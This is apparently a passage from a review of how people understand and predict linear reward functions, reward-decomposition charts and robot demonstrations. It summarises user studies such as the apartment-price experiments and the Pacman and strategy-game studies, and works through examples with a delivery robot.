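Comparing two routes can take little arithmetic, because only their differences matter. On the delivery robot's one-patch map, the detour avoids a 3-point penalty for mud but adds a 2-point penalty for extra actions, and the weight for recharging doesn't affect the comparison. With n features, a comparison takes at most n multiplications, one for each feature on which the routes differ, followed by a sum.

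The number of pairwise trade-offs, n(n − 1)/2, grows faster than the number of features, from 3 with three features to 28 with eight. Seven ratios between the weights determine all 28, so nobody has to memorize every one. But people who rely on rules of thumb have to derive the trade-offs they don't already know. Someone who knows that a patch of mud lowers the reward as much as three actions do, and that a recharge makes up for three and a half actions, still has to work out that a recharge slightly outweighs a patch of mud.

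Extra features also leave fewer easy comparisons. If one route is better on every feature, it scores higher whatever the size of the weights, and a person can skip the arithmetic. Suppose each feature is equally likely to favor either of two routes, independently of the others. One route is then better on every feature in half of comparisons with two features, but in only 1 of 128 with eight. The last column of the table extends this to ten routes and gives the average number of routes that no other route beats on every feature.

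| Features | Products per comparison | Pairwise trade-offs | Chance that one of two routes wins on every feature | Routes out of ten left to weigh up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 2 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 in 4 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 1 in 16 | 8.1 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 1 in 128 | 9.7 |

A person can immediately rule out about seven of the ten routes when there are two features, but nearly none when there are eight. People can probably rule out more routes on real maps, because a longer route tends to both take more time and use more battery, so the features favor the same routes more often than they would by chance.

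### Remembering the weights

Working memory holds what a person is currently thinking about. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites the psychologist George Miller's 1956 argument that it has room for about seven items. Later estimates are three to five. An item can be a group, or chunk, so the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA than one by one. Each weight in a reward function comes with a name, a sign and a number, so someone who has seen eight weights once will probably forget some of them, but may remember three.

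Practice helps people predict a model's output when the model has few features. In a pilot study reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), participants estimated apartment prices before seeing a model's predictions. Those who had seen a model with two visible weights on earlier apartments made initial estimates closer to its predictions than those who had seen other versions. The researchers suspect that these participants had learned the two weights, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and were applying them to new apartments.

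People don't have to remember the weights if a display keeps them in view. If memory were the only difficulty, people should predict about as well with eight visible weights as with two.

### Two visible weights or eight

The main experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put this to the test. They recruited 1,250 people online, most of whom had to guess what a model would predict for apartments in New York City. Like a linear reward function, the model was a weighted sum. One version used two features:

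price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version kept these numbers and added six features, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the weights and others saw the model as a black box, but everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. They saw the model's predictions for ten practice apartments and then guessed its predictions for new ones.

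People who saw two weights made the smallest errors, and people who saw eight made the largest, even compared with people who saw none. Both results held up when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and divided the prices by ten. The researchers had predicted the advantage of seeing two weights but found the disadvantage of seeing eight in a later analysis, so the second result deserves somewhat less confidence.

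In both experiments, the number of features made more difference to people who could see the weights than to people who couldn't. Displaying the weights directly didn't protect people from the effect of added features in this price model. Sanneman and Shah's reported results don't establish whether it does so for reward functions.

The six extra features didn't change the answers. The researchers rounded the model's predictions to the nearest $100,000 and chose ten ordinary test apartments on which the two versions agreed. For example, the two-feature version priced a 925-square-foot apartment with one bathroom at $1,015,000 and the eight-feature version priced it at $957,560, both of which round to $1 million. A person who saw eight weights could have ignored six of them and still been right on all ten apartments. The extra numbers must have made prediction harder in some other way, perhaps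 by slowing people down until they gave up on the arithmetic and guessed.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that a negative weight in the eight-feature version could also have contributed to the difficulty. The weight was on the total number of rooms, to correct for its overlap with the number of bedrooms, and people may have found it confusing or thought it was a mistake. A reward function with overlapping features can have the same problem. The experiment also can't show at what number of features between two and eight the difficulty begins.

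Seeing the weights also made people worse at catching the model's mistakes. Both versions of the model overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, at about $1.5 million. In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights corrected this less than people who didn't. In a later experiment with 800 people, a message pointing out the unusual layout removed the difference. The researchers attribute the effect to information overload, but this last experiment used only the two-feature model, so a long list of features can't be the only cause. Someone checking a robot could likewise focus on the weights and overlook something odd about the map.

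### Combining the features one at a time

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to isolating the combining step. Participants received a worksheet for a logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted inputs and outputs yes or no depending on the total. The worksheet had two, three or five inputs, with a blank for each input multiplied by its weight and instructions for adding up the results.

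Of the 930 people in the analysis, 592 (64 percent) got the right answer, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. All 930 then saw a slightly different input and had to predict the model's answer without filling in a new sheet, and 579 (62 percent) got that right. More than a third of the participants therefore failed at a task with nothing to memorize and every operation written out. Some of the failures may be due to the last line of the worksheet, which asked people to calculate a power of 2.7, a step that a linear reward function doesn't have.

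Slack and colleagues expected accuracy to fall as the number of operations rose. Accuracy clearly fell for decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple questions, but they found no clear trend for logistic regression. They suggest the range they tested may have been too narrow to show one. They had planned a version with ten inputs but dropped it after a pilot study because people took too long.

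People can sometimes stay accurate by taking more time. Lage and colleagues ran six experiments in which people used lists of if-then rules to recommend food or medicine to imaginary aliens. They recruited 900 people and analyzed the 367 who met their criteria, mainly by passing the practice questions. Each extra line in the list added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each newly defined concept added about six. Neither had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers think the effects appeared in response time because the instructions told participants to put accuracy before speed.

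The gap between one second and six is relevant to reward functions. A person can skim a list of rules for the one that applies and skip the rest. However, the questions about new concepts required people to work through all of them. A weighted sum is more like the second case, because every feature on which two routes differ affects the result. An extra feature could therefore take a reader longer to process than an extra rule, and a supervisor with only a few seconds may have to answer before finishing the sum.

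### Considering several variables together

People hit a much lower limit when they can't break a problem into parts. Halford, Baker and colleagues tested this in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) by showing 30 academics bar graphs with incomplete descriptions and asking them to fill in the gaps. The graphs showed interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the others. In a two-way interaction, for example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, but more strongly for chocolate cake than for fruit cake. The interaction becomes three-way if that difference also depends on whether the cake has icing.

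Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and people did no better than chance on five-way ones. According to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), one comment about the four-way problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* describes a similar task later given to 86 students, but it used no more than four variables, so it couldn't test whether performance falls to chance at five.

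Halford and colleagues chose interactions because a person has to consider all the variables together. With a weighted sum, a person can work out one product, add it to a running total and move on to the next, so people may be able to handle more than four features.

The limit could still matter when people skip the arithmetic and try to see the answer at a glance. The delivery robot's reward is a simple sum, but the features interact in determining its route. A patch of mud always subtracts 3 points, but whether it changes the route depends on how long the detour is, whether the detour has gravel and whether the direct route passes a recharging station. Someone trying to take in all of this at once faces a problem much like the one posed by the four-way graphs.

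Halford warned that overloaded workers may fall back on a simplified version of their task and make the wrong decision. Someone predicting the delivery robot's route might naturally simplify its reward function to "it avoids mud". This rule predicts the right route on the one-patch map but the wrong one on the two-patch map, so a person who relied on it might not notice the problem for some time.

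### Judging from several cues

Much more research has studied how people make judgments from cues, which are pieces of information such as a patient's fever or a job candidate's test score. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. The version published in 2008 covers 249 tasks.

These studies measure people's choice of weights separately from how steadily they apply them. Researchers fit one weighted sum of the cues to a person's judgments and another to the true outcomes. Matching is the correlation between the two sums' predictions, which indicates whether the person gives the cues roughly the right weights. Consistency is how closely the person's judgments follow the sum fitted to them, which indicates how steadily the person applies those weights. Achievement is the correlation between the judgments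 and the true outcomes.

| Cues | Matching | Consistency | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| More than 3 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

People with many cues applied their weights as consistently as people with few, but their weights were less accurate. In most of the tasks, people learned over repeated rounds, many of them from outcomes alone. Showing people the weights directly removes this difficulty, so the drop in matching is more relevant to people who have to infer a reward function from a robot's behavior. Karelaia and Hogarth also found that people learned more when researchers told them how the cues related to the outcome, whereas seeing only the outcomes didn't reliably help.

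The tasks with more cues also differed in other ways, which could explain some of the drop in matching. All 48 field studies had more than three cues. Among tasks with three cues, 80 percent used cues that were unrelated to one another, compared with 15 percent of tasks with more than three. Achievement differed significantly in the statistical sense between tasks with two cues and tasks with more than three, but not between tasks with three cues and tasks with more than three.

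Researchers also disagree about whether the number of cues affects how consistent people are. An overview from the Brunswik Society (2025), citing a 1992 review, lists it as a factor, but Karelaia and Hogarth's averages don't show this effect. A common explanation, described in *Precise/not precise (PNP)*, is that people are inconsistent because they roughly estimate each cue's effect instead of calculating with a formula. People who can see a robot's weights could calculate, but they may well estimate anyway.

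In the four studies in *Improving judgment accuracy by sequential adjustment*, most people judged more accurately when they received the same cues one at a time instead of all together. The benefit disappeared when they had to start with a cue of little value. A display could show the robot's reward weights one at a time, starting with the largest, and this would be easy to test against an ordinary list.

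### Planning

None of these tasks required planning. The apartment was already on the screen, and a single sum gave its price. Someone predicting a robot's behavior also has to think of the routes it might take. The grid task that Sanneman and colleagues used had 70 possible paths. Scoring each one separately would take 210 multiplications with three features and 560 with eight.

People presumably discard most routes early and compare a few good ones rather than doing anything like this. But as features are added, fewer routes are worse than another route on every feature, so it gets harder to discard them. If people already have trouble with a single sum of eight products, they could have much more trouble with a route problem that has eight features.

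Participants in the apartment experiment had to estimate a price, so every arithmetic error made their answer less accurate. Someone predicting a route only has to identify the one that scores highest, so small errors often make no difference. The apartment results therefore support the claim that more features are harder to combine, but they can't show how many more routes people would get wrong.

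An extra feature can also make planning easier. Suppose the delivery robot gets a penalty of 100 for using stairs. Its reward function now has four features instead of three, but a person can rule out every route with stairs as long as some reasonable route avoids them. If half the routes on the map have stairs, the person has only half as many routes to compare.

### How the weights are spread

The example of the stairs works because one weight is much larger than the others. More generally, the sizes of the weights can matter as much as their number. Suppose a robot's reward function has four features that a route either has or lacks, with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each weight is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones (8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1, for example). To compare two routes, a person can check the features from the largest weight down, stop at the first one on which the routes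 differ, and choose the route that has it. The remaining features can't outweigh that one, so this shortcut always agrees with the full sum. It would also work for ten features if each weight were twice the next.

The shortcut can fail with weights of 4, 3, 3 and 2, because a route with only the first feature scores 4, while a route with only the second and third scores 6. Four yes-or-no features allow 16 combinations, which form 120 pairs. In 65 of these pairs, one route has every feature the other has and more, so nobody needs the weights to choose. The features conflict in the other 55. The shortcut picks the worse route in 9 of those, and the routes tie in another 5. A person who knew only the order of the weights would therefore do quite well on randomly chosen pairs, so a test of such pairs could overstate people's understanding.

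The shortcut also only works if the features are yes-or-no. The delivery robot's reward depends on how many actions it takes, and enough actions can outweigh any other feature, as they do on the two-patch map. Even if the penalty for mud were 8 points, a detour of nine extra actions would be too long.

Cue studies suggest that steep weights can be hard for people to learn. Karelaia and Hogarth call weights non-compensatory when each one exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones, as with 8, 4, 2 and 1. People did worst on tasks with such weights, with an average achievement of 0.51, compared with 0.57 where smaller cues could together outweigh a larger one and 0.66 where all the cues had equal weight. They suggest that people start with simplified expectations, which fit equal weights best, and have a lot to learn when the weights differ.

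A visible list could change this, since people who can read the weights don't have to discover that they are steep. They only have to notice that the shortcut works, and the display could include a note saying so. When the weights are equal, people can instead count how many features favor each route. Eight equal weights may therefore be easier to use than four weights of 4, 3, 3 and 2. Researchers who compare short reward functions with long ones should keep the spread of the weights similar, or they may mistake an effect of the weights for an effect of the number of features.

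## Lists of weights and charts of reward components

In Sanneman and Shah's experiments, direct display worked well at every level of complexity. But with a list of weights, the reader still has to find out how much of each feature a route contains and do the arithmetic. A chart of reward components removes most of this work, but it usually contains many more values than the list.

### The scale problem

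Suppose the delivery robot makes a trip of twelve actions that crosses one patch of mud. The weight for an action is −1 and the weight for mud is −3, so the actions lower the total reward by 12 points and the mud lowers it by 3. A reader who glances at the list could conclude that mud matters three times as much as actions, because the list shows the weight of a single action but not how many actions the trip takes.

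The order of the weights also depends on the engineer's choice of units. If the action feature counted blocks of ten actions, its weight would be −10, the largest in size on the list, and the robot would drive exactly as before. Lee's method of scaling the weights so that their squares add up to 1 doesn't remove this dependence, because it multiplies every weight by the same number. The choice of units also affects tests that ask people to rank features by the size of their weights. Someone who has watched the robot make long trips might sensibly rank actions first and be marked wrong.

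*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a real case of this. Septon and colleagues trained three agents to play the video game Pacman, in which the player eats pills in a maze while avoiding ghosts, and can eat the ghosts for a short time after swallowing a power pill. One agent received 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and 20 for the first ghost, with more for each further ghost. It went mainly for normal pills, even though each earned the least, because the maze has so many of them. For the other two agents, the researchers multiplied each kind of reward by a different factor.

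| Agent | Normal pill | Power pill | First ghost | Order by size of reward | Actual priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pill | 1 | 5 | 20 | Ghosts, power pills, normal pills | Normal pills, power pills, ghosts |
| Power pill | 0.01 | 5 | 0.2 | Power pills, ghosts, normal pills | Power pills, then the other two equally |
| Ghost | 0.1 | 0.5 | 200 | Ghosts, power pills, normal pills | Ghosts, normal pills, power pills |

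The researchers worked out each agent's actual priorities by watching its actions and predicted rewards over several full games. A person who judged these priorities by the size of the rewards would get four of the nine pairwise comparisons right, and none of the three for the first agent.

### Scaling weights by typical amounts

A designer can fix the list by multiplying each weight by the amount of that feature on a typical trip. Suppose the delivery robot typically takes twelve actions and crosses one patch of mud per trip, and recharges on one trip in five. The scaled values are −12 for actions, −3 for mud and +0.7 for recharging, and they show how much each feature contributes to the robot's total reward.

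They can still mislead someone who wants to predict a route. If even the shortest route takes ten actions, the robot loses 10 of those 12 points whatever it does. The robot's choice depends on how much the routes differ, so multiplying each weight by the typical difference between competing routes is better for predictions. Suppose the two best routes usually differ by two actions and one patch of mud, and on every fifth trip one of them passes a recharging station.

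| Feature | Weight | Weight × typical amount | Size of weight × typical difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharging | +3.5 | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| Mud | −3 | −3 | 3 |
| Actions | −1 | −12 | 2 |

Each column ranks a different feature first. Recharging has the largest weight, actions make up most of the total, and mud has the most influence on the choice of route. Each column is correct, but a display should make clear which one it shows. Changing a feature's units doesn't affect the last two columns, because a weight ten times as large is multiplied by an amount ten times as small.

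The scaled values depend on where the robot works. In a building with longer corridors and no mud, the designer would have to recalculate them, though the original weights would still hold. A display could show both, for example "mud: −3 per patch, about −3 per trip", but that doubles how many numbers the list contains.

### Splitting a predicted reward into bars

Reward decomposition includes the amounts automatically, because it starts from the reward that the agent expects to collect. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, write the prediction as a sum:

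Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

Here Q(s,a) is the Q-value, or predicted future reward, of action a in situation s. Q_c(s,a) is the part of it that comes from component c, such as mud. A chart shows each part as a bar, and the agent chooses the action whose bars have the largest sum.

After every action, the agent adjusts its estimate for each component:

Q_c(s,a) ← (1 − α)Q_c(s,a) + α[R_c(s,a) + γQ_c(s′,a′)]

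The term in square brackets is the reward just received from that component plus the agent's estimate for the next situation s′ and next action a′. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves toward this new one. The discount factor γ reduces the value of later rewards.

Discounting makes the bars harder to interpret. Anderson and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, so each step of delay reduces a reward by 10 percent. With that factor, the twelve actions of the delivery robot's trip would give a bar of −7.2 instead of −12. A patch of mud that the robot crosses on its sixth action would give −1.8 instead of −3. To work out the weights from these bars, a reader would have to undo the discounting as well as count the actions.

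An engineer also can't add the bars to just any finished agent, because the agent and its reward function have to be designed for reward decomposition, as *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) points out. Language models may make part of this work easier. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model receives the code of a reward function and returns a version split into components, each with a short name.

### How quickly the bars multiply

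A full chart has one bar for each component of each action, so six components and four actions give 24 bars. A seventh component would add one line to a list of weights but four bars to this chart. The reader also needs a new chart for each situation. The table shows the number of bars for the strategy game that Anderson and colleagues used and the two games that Septon and colleagues used.

| Game | Components | Actions shown | Bars per situation | Situations | Total bars |
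|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy game | 6 | 4 | 24 | 14 | 336 |
| Highway driving | 3 | 5 | 15 | 8 per agent | 120 per agent |
| Pacman | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 per agent | 20 per agent |

Pacman has nine actions, several of them redundant, and a full chart would have needed 36 bars. Septon and colleagues showed only the bars for the action the agent chose. This keeps the chart short, but a reader can't see why the agent rejected the alternatives.

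Another way to shorten the chart is to show the differences between two actions. Two bars (+3 for mud and −2 for actions) are enough to explain the detour on the delivery robot's one-patch map. A reward function with ten features would need at most ten bars.

### Bars and saliency maps in a strategy game

Anderson and colleagues tested the full chart on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom were studying computer science or had taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent control a tank that had to attack an object in one of four quadrants of a map. The six reward components covered damaging and destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities.

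One group saw only the game, and the other three also saw reward bars, saliency maps, or both. A saliency map highlights the parts of the game that most affect the agent's predictions. At each of 14 decisions, people predicted what the tank would attack, then saw what it did, along with any explanation their group received. The bars could therefore help people only with later predictions.

Afterwards, people described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored these descriptions to measure people's mental models. Most of the marks were for four basic points, including that the agent tries to maximize its score and attacks enemies rather than friends. Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005).

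Bars may still help without saliency maps. Taken together, the two groups that saw bars scored significantly higher than the two that didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086). Each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from bars alone.

The bars helped people notice a flaw in the agent, although only eight did, all of whom had seen the bars. The agent predicted large penalties for damaging friendly forts even when it was attacking an enemy. During training it had sometimes acted at random and hit friendly forts, and its predictions still allowed for such accidents after the random actions had stopped. A list of weights couldn't have revealed this flaw, because it was in the agent's predictions and not in its reward function.

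The agent also ignored enemy tanks whenever it could attack a different enemy, which surprised most people. The two groups that saw bars made the best predictions at all three decisions with an enemy tank on the map. But people might have learned to expect this from a list of the six components' names, without bars, because none of the components rewarded damaging a tank.

People who saw the bars reported significantly higher mental demand on the NASA-TLX than those who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007). People who saw both felt more time pressure than the researchers expected from adding the separate effects of the two. The design may explain part of this, since they could look at four rows of saliency maps while the group with maps alone had one.

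At three of the 14 decisions, people who saw both explanations made the worst predictions, and people who saw neither made the best. At one of these decisions, a participant without explanations correctly predicted that the tank would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations tried to account for the tank's own health, which targets were friends or enemies, and which enemies were healthiest, and predicted the wrong target. At four other decisions, at least three quarters of the people without explanations were right, which left little room for explanations to improve predictions.

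No group's predictions improved over the session, and Anderson and colleagues considered it unclear whether the bars helped people predict the agent's actions overall. When justifying their predictions, people who saw only the bars referred to the current state of the game for an average of 9.1 decisions, compared with 11.6 for people who saw no explanation. Studying the chart may have distracted them from the map, much as people in the apartment experiments studied the weights and overlooked an odd layout.

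The reward function had six components throughout, so the experiment can't show whether fewer would have been less tiring. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes the same 124 participants, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

### Bars with summaries and videos

Septon and colleagues got clearer results with fewer bars. They ran one study with 127 people and a highway driving game, and another with 159 people and Pacman. Participants had to say which of two reward components an agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent between them. Some saw bars and some didn't, and within each group, some saw a policy summary made up of decisive moments while others saw random moments.

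Bars improved the answers in both games. The summary of decisive moments helped only in Pacman, and combining it with bars was no better on average than bars alone. The combination may have helped when an agent's priorities were close. For a driving agent that received 8 points for speed and 5 for changing lanes, people shown bars and decisive moments got 55 percent of the comparisons right, against 44 percent for people shown bars and random moments. The margins of error overlap, so this difference could be due to chance. Without bars, people shown decisive moments got 26 percent right, and people shown random moments got 18 percent.

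The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bars, because people who had them saw still images while the others saw short videos. The researchers also suspect that the task suited the bars unusually well, because participants answered questions about priorities, which the bars show almost directly.

Neither study had a group that saw a plain list of weights. In the driving game, the right answers followed the order of the agent's rewards, so people could have answered every question from a list of three numbers. In Pacman, the same kind of list would have misled people about all three agents. Bar charts are therefore most likely to be worth the extra reading when features occur in very different amounts.

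Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, used the driving game again to compare bars with videos. Each video showed the outcome of the agent's choice next to the outcome its second choice would have had. The study had 115 participants, who each saw one kind of explanation. On average, they answered 45 percent of the questions correctly with bars, 42 percent with videos and 64 percent with both. Participants who saw only an ordinary summary of the agent's behavior averaged 31 percent.

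A second study with 49 people gave similar results, although everyone saw the combination last and might have improved with practice. Of these participants, 53 percent ranked the combination as their least favorite format, even though they did best with it.

Adding a second explanation helped in the driving game but sometimes made predictions worse in the strategy game. The amount of material may partly explain the difference. The combined display in the driving game had six bars, covering three components for each of two actions, while the one in the strategy game had 24 bars and several rows of saliency maps. The tasks also differed. In the driving game, Amitai and colleagues asked people about the agent's priorities and let them look back at the explanations while answering.

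### Whether expertise helps

Reinforcement learning experts also misjudge how weights add up. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 of them to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal was to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. The experts chose the reward for each step spent in one of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither.

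Fifty-three percent of the experts wrote a reward function that failed to encode the task. They tended to judge how good each situation was by itself, while the agent adds up its rewards over the whole run.

Muslimani and colleagues used the same grid world for the 2025 study in which 11 practitioners chose between reward functions. One pair, in the order given above, was (0, 0, 10, 10) and (−0.05, 0.2, 1, 1). Both reward a step without hunger much more than a step with it, but agents trained on the first spent about 50 steps without hunger, compared with fewer than two for agents trained on the second.

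A likely reason is the reward of 0.2 for being hungry but not thirsty. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking can collect about 35 points this way in 200 steps, even though 0.2 looks small beside a reward of 1. The agent would earn more by going back and forth between water and food, but it has to discover that first.

Given only the numbers, the practitioners chose the better reward function 65 percent of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than guessing. Three others chose correctly every time. One participant wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

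In another part of the study, the same people saw an alignment score for each reward function. The score compares two rankings of the same 12 runs, one representing an expert's preferences and the other based on each run's total reward under that function. With no ties, the score is the number of pairs of runs on which the rankings agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. If the rankings agree on five pairs out of six, the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

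With the score, participants chose correctly 93 percent of the time and reported a lower workload. They also took about half as long, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. The score did the multiplying and adding for them, so the improvement suggests that they had struggled with the arithmetic. But a person can pick the higher of two scores without understanding either reward function. Nearly all the participants said the alignment information improved their understanding, but the study didn't test this by asking them to predict behavior.

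In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set the weights themselves for eight features of Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. The game's standard weights differ greatly in scale, so giving every feature the same weight doesn't work. All the practitioners saw the total reward their weights gave each example landing, and six also saw the alignment score.

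Agents trained with participants' final weights landed on the target in 63 percent of runs when the participant had seen the score and 20 percent when they hadn't. With the game's standard weights, agents always succeeded. Participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it, so even specialists who could see the effect of every change found eight weights laborious to set. The results can't show that eight weights are harder than four, because the two studies used different games and tasks.

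None of these studies compared specialists with laypeople, so they don't show how much expertise helps. Anderson and colleagues' results hint at the effect of experience with the task. Among people who saw no explanation, those who had played strategy games for at least ten hours tended to describe the agent better (a correlation of 0.44). Among those who saw only bars, the correlation was −0.02. The bars may have given newcomers some of what experienced players already knew, but correlations in groups this small are imprecise.

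### Numbers, charts and words

None of the studies described here gave one group a list of numbers, another a chart and another a verbal statement of the same weights. The nearest comparison is in the 2025 practitioner study, where participants used the alignment score with and without a chart, though the chart showed how rankings of runs differed rather than the weights. Participants chose correctly 95 percent of the time with the chart and 93 percent without it. Most (73 percent) liked the version with the chart best.

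The formats preserve different information. "Mud matters more than actions" gives only the order of two weights. "One patch of mud costs as much as three actions" also gives their ratio, and it avoids the scale problem because it includes the amounts. A reward function with ten features would need nine such sentences.

A bar chart of the weights makes their sizes easy to compare, which is a drawback if the units are misleading. It also makes small weights hard to see next to a very large one. A radar chart, which places each weight on its own spoke and joins the points, adds a distortion because the enclosed area depends on the order of the weights. Weights of 4, 1, 4 and 1 enclose an area of 8, but the same weights in the order 4, 4, 1, 1 enclose 12.5. A reader who judges by area would think the weights in the second chart were larger.

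A fair test would show the same reward functions in each format, with few features and with many, and ask people both to rank the features and to predict routes. It should also include a list in which each weight is scaled by how much its feature typically differs between routes. Otherwise, people might do better with a chart of reward components only because it includes the feature amounts, and the researchers might attribute the improvement to the bars.

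## Example behaviors, with and without the weights

Lists and bar charts give people the weights and leave them to work out the robot's behavior. When people see example behaviors instead, they have to infer the weights, or at least enough about them to predict the robot's next route. None of the user studies described here deliberately varied the number of features, and most used reward functions with only three, so they show how well people learn from examples when the reward function is short. The geometry of inferring weights from behavior is a reason to expect more trouble with a long one.

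### From a route to a range of weights

A route is informative because of the routes the robot didn't take. If the robot always chooses the route with the highest reward, the one it took (τ*) must score at least as well as any alternative (τ):

w·(φ(τ*) − φ(τ)) ≥ 0

Lee and colleagues base their teaching methods on this condition. For the delivery robot, it gives the bounds mentioned earlier. If each action has a weight of −1 and the robot takes a two-action detour around mud, the weight for mud must be −2 or lower. If the robot goes through mud rather than take a four-action detour, the weight must be −4 or higher.

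Mathematicians call such a condition a half-space constraint, because it divides all possible weights into two halves and rules one out. Scaling the weights so that their squares add up to 1 turns every reward function with three features into a point on a sphere, and each constraint cuts the sphere through its center. The observer discards one side of each cut, and the remaining area measures how uncertain they still are about the weights.

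The table follows someone who starts with no idea of the delivery robot's weights. Each row adds to the ones above it.

| What the robot does | Share of the sphere left |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100% |
| Takes a two-action detour around mud, wasting no steps | 7.4% |
| Declines a four-action detour around mud | 3.5% |
| Takes a two-action detour to recharge, but declines a four-action one | 0.4% |

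Four routes rule out more than 99 percent of the possible weights, but the observer can't tell whether a recharge makes up for a patch of mud, because each could be worth anything from two to four actions. To find out, the observer needs another example, such as a route that crosses mud to reach a recharging station when an equally long route avoids both.

The observer also has to count the features as the robot does. The robot declined the detour on the two-patch map, where it appears to count mud only once. Someone who counts each patch would conclude that the penalty for two patches equals at most four actions, so the penalty for one equals at most two. Since the earlier detour showed that the penalty for one patch is at least two actions, they would settle on exactly two. Their answer would be wrong despite sound reasoning, and nothing in the two examples would reveal the mistake.

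### Why more features call for more examples

With each added feature, an observer has to find upper and lower bounds for one more ratio. One route can provide several constraints, as the first detour did by showing that both mud and actions lower the reward. Well-chosen examples may therefore need fewer than two routes per ratio, but the total number of routes still rises with every feature.

The bounds on each feature's worth also have to get tighter as the number of features grows. Suppose an observer knows how many actions each feature is worth, give or take one. If two routes differ by one unit of a single feature, the observer's comparison is off by at most 1 point. If they differ by one unit in each of nine features, it could be off by as much as 9 points. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but the total error from nine features will usually be larger than the error from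 one.

Tighter bounds require more elaborate maps. On a square grid, two routes between the same points always differ by an even number of actions, so the robot can only weigh one patch of mud against an even number of extra actions. To narrow the penalty for mud from between two and four actions to between 2.7 and 3.3, the observer could watch the robot choose whether to cross three separate patches. The robot would take a detour of eight extra actions to avoid their total penalty of 9 points, but not a detour of ten. A person would have to notice all three patches, count the actions on both routes and divide the difference by three.

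The share of the sphere that remains is a poor measure of progress when the number of features changes. Someone who knows only the sign of each weight has narrowed the sphere to 1/8 with three features and to 1/1,024 with ten, although they know the same amount about each feature. The share of new maps on which they could predict the route would be a fairer measure.

### Which predictions are hard

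Lee and colleagues use the same geometry to estimate how hard a test will be. They compare the weights a person might believe in with the weights that lead to the correct route. If most of the weights the person might believe in lead to the correct route, the test is easy.

Take someone who knows only the signs of the delivery robot's three weights and considers all the remaining possibilities equally likely. On three simple maps with two sensible routes each, their chances differ widely:

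| What the robot does | Share of beliefs that predict it |
|---|---|
| Goes through mud instead of taking a four-action detour | 84% |
| Crosses mud to recharge, when an equally long route does neither | 50% |
| Takes a two-action detour around mud | 30% |

Lee and colleagues assumed this level of knowledge when they chose the easy, medium and hard tests for their 2022 study. In each of the three grid worlds, participants learned the names of the features, watched five to seven demonstrations to infer the weights, and then drew the best route on new maps. Abstract shapes replaced objects such as mud and batteries, so people couldn't guess the weights from everyday knowledge.

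People got 71 percent correct on the medium tests, compared with 86 percent on the easy ones and 40 percent on the hard ones. Their confidence also tended to fall as the tests got harder, so they evidently had some sense of when they were guessing, though the rank correlation was only moderate (−0.36).

A researcher could use the measure to pick maps with the same overlap for a reward function with three features and one with ten, so that more features didn't automatically mean harder questions. How well this worked would depend on the assumption that people consider every set of weights with the right signs equally likely, which they probably don't.

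### Choosing examples for a human observer

Standard inverse reinforcement learning compares the robot's route with alternatives that change one action and then continue optimally. In one such alternative, the robot might step around the mud on the way out but walk through it on the way back, which a sensible robot wouldn't do. A person who has just seen the robot avoid mud is more likely to imagine it avoiding mud for the whole trip.

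Lee and colleagues (2022) sample sets of weights that the person might still believe in, work out the route each set implies, and show the example that would rule out the most sets. A person who thinks mud is terrible expects a four-action detour, so seeing the robot walk straight through teaches them a lot. Lee and colleagues also tried introducing the features gradually, for example mud and actions first, then recharging and actions, then all three.

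| Choice of examples | Features introduced gradually | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| Standard | Yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Based on beliefs | No | 75% | 42% | 63% |
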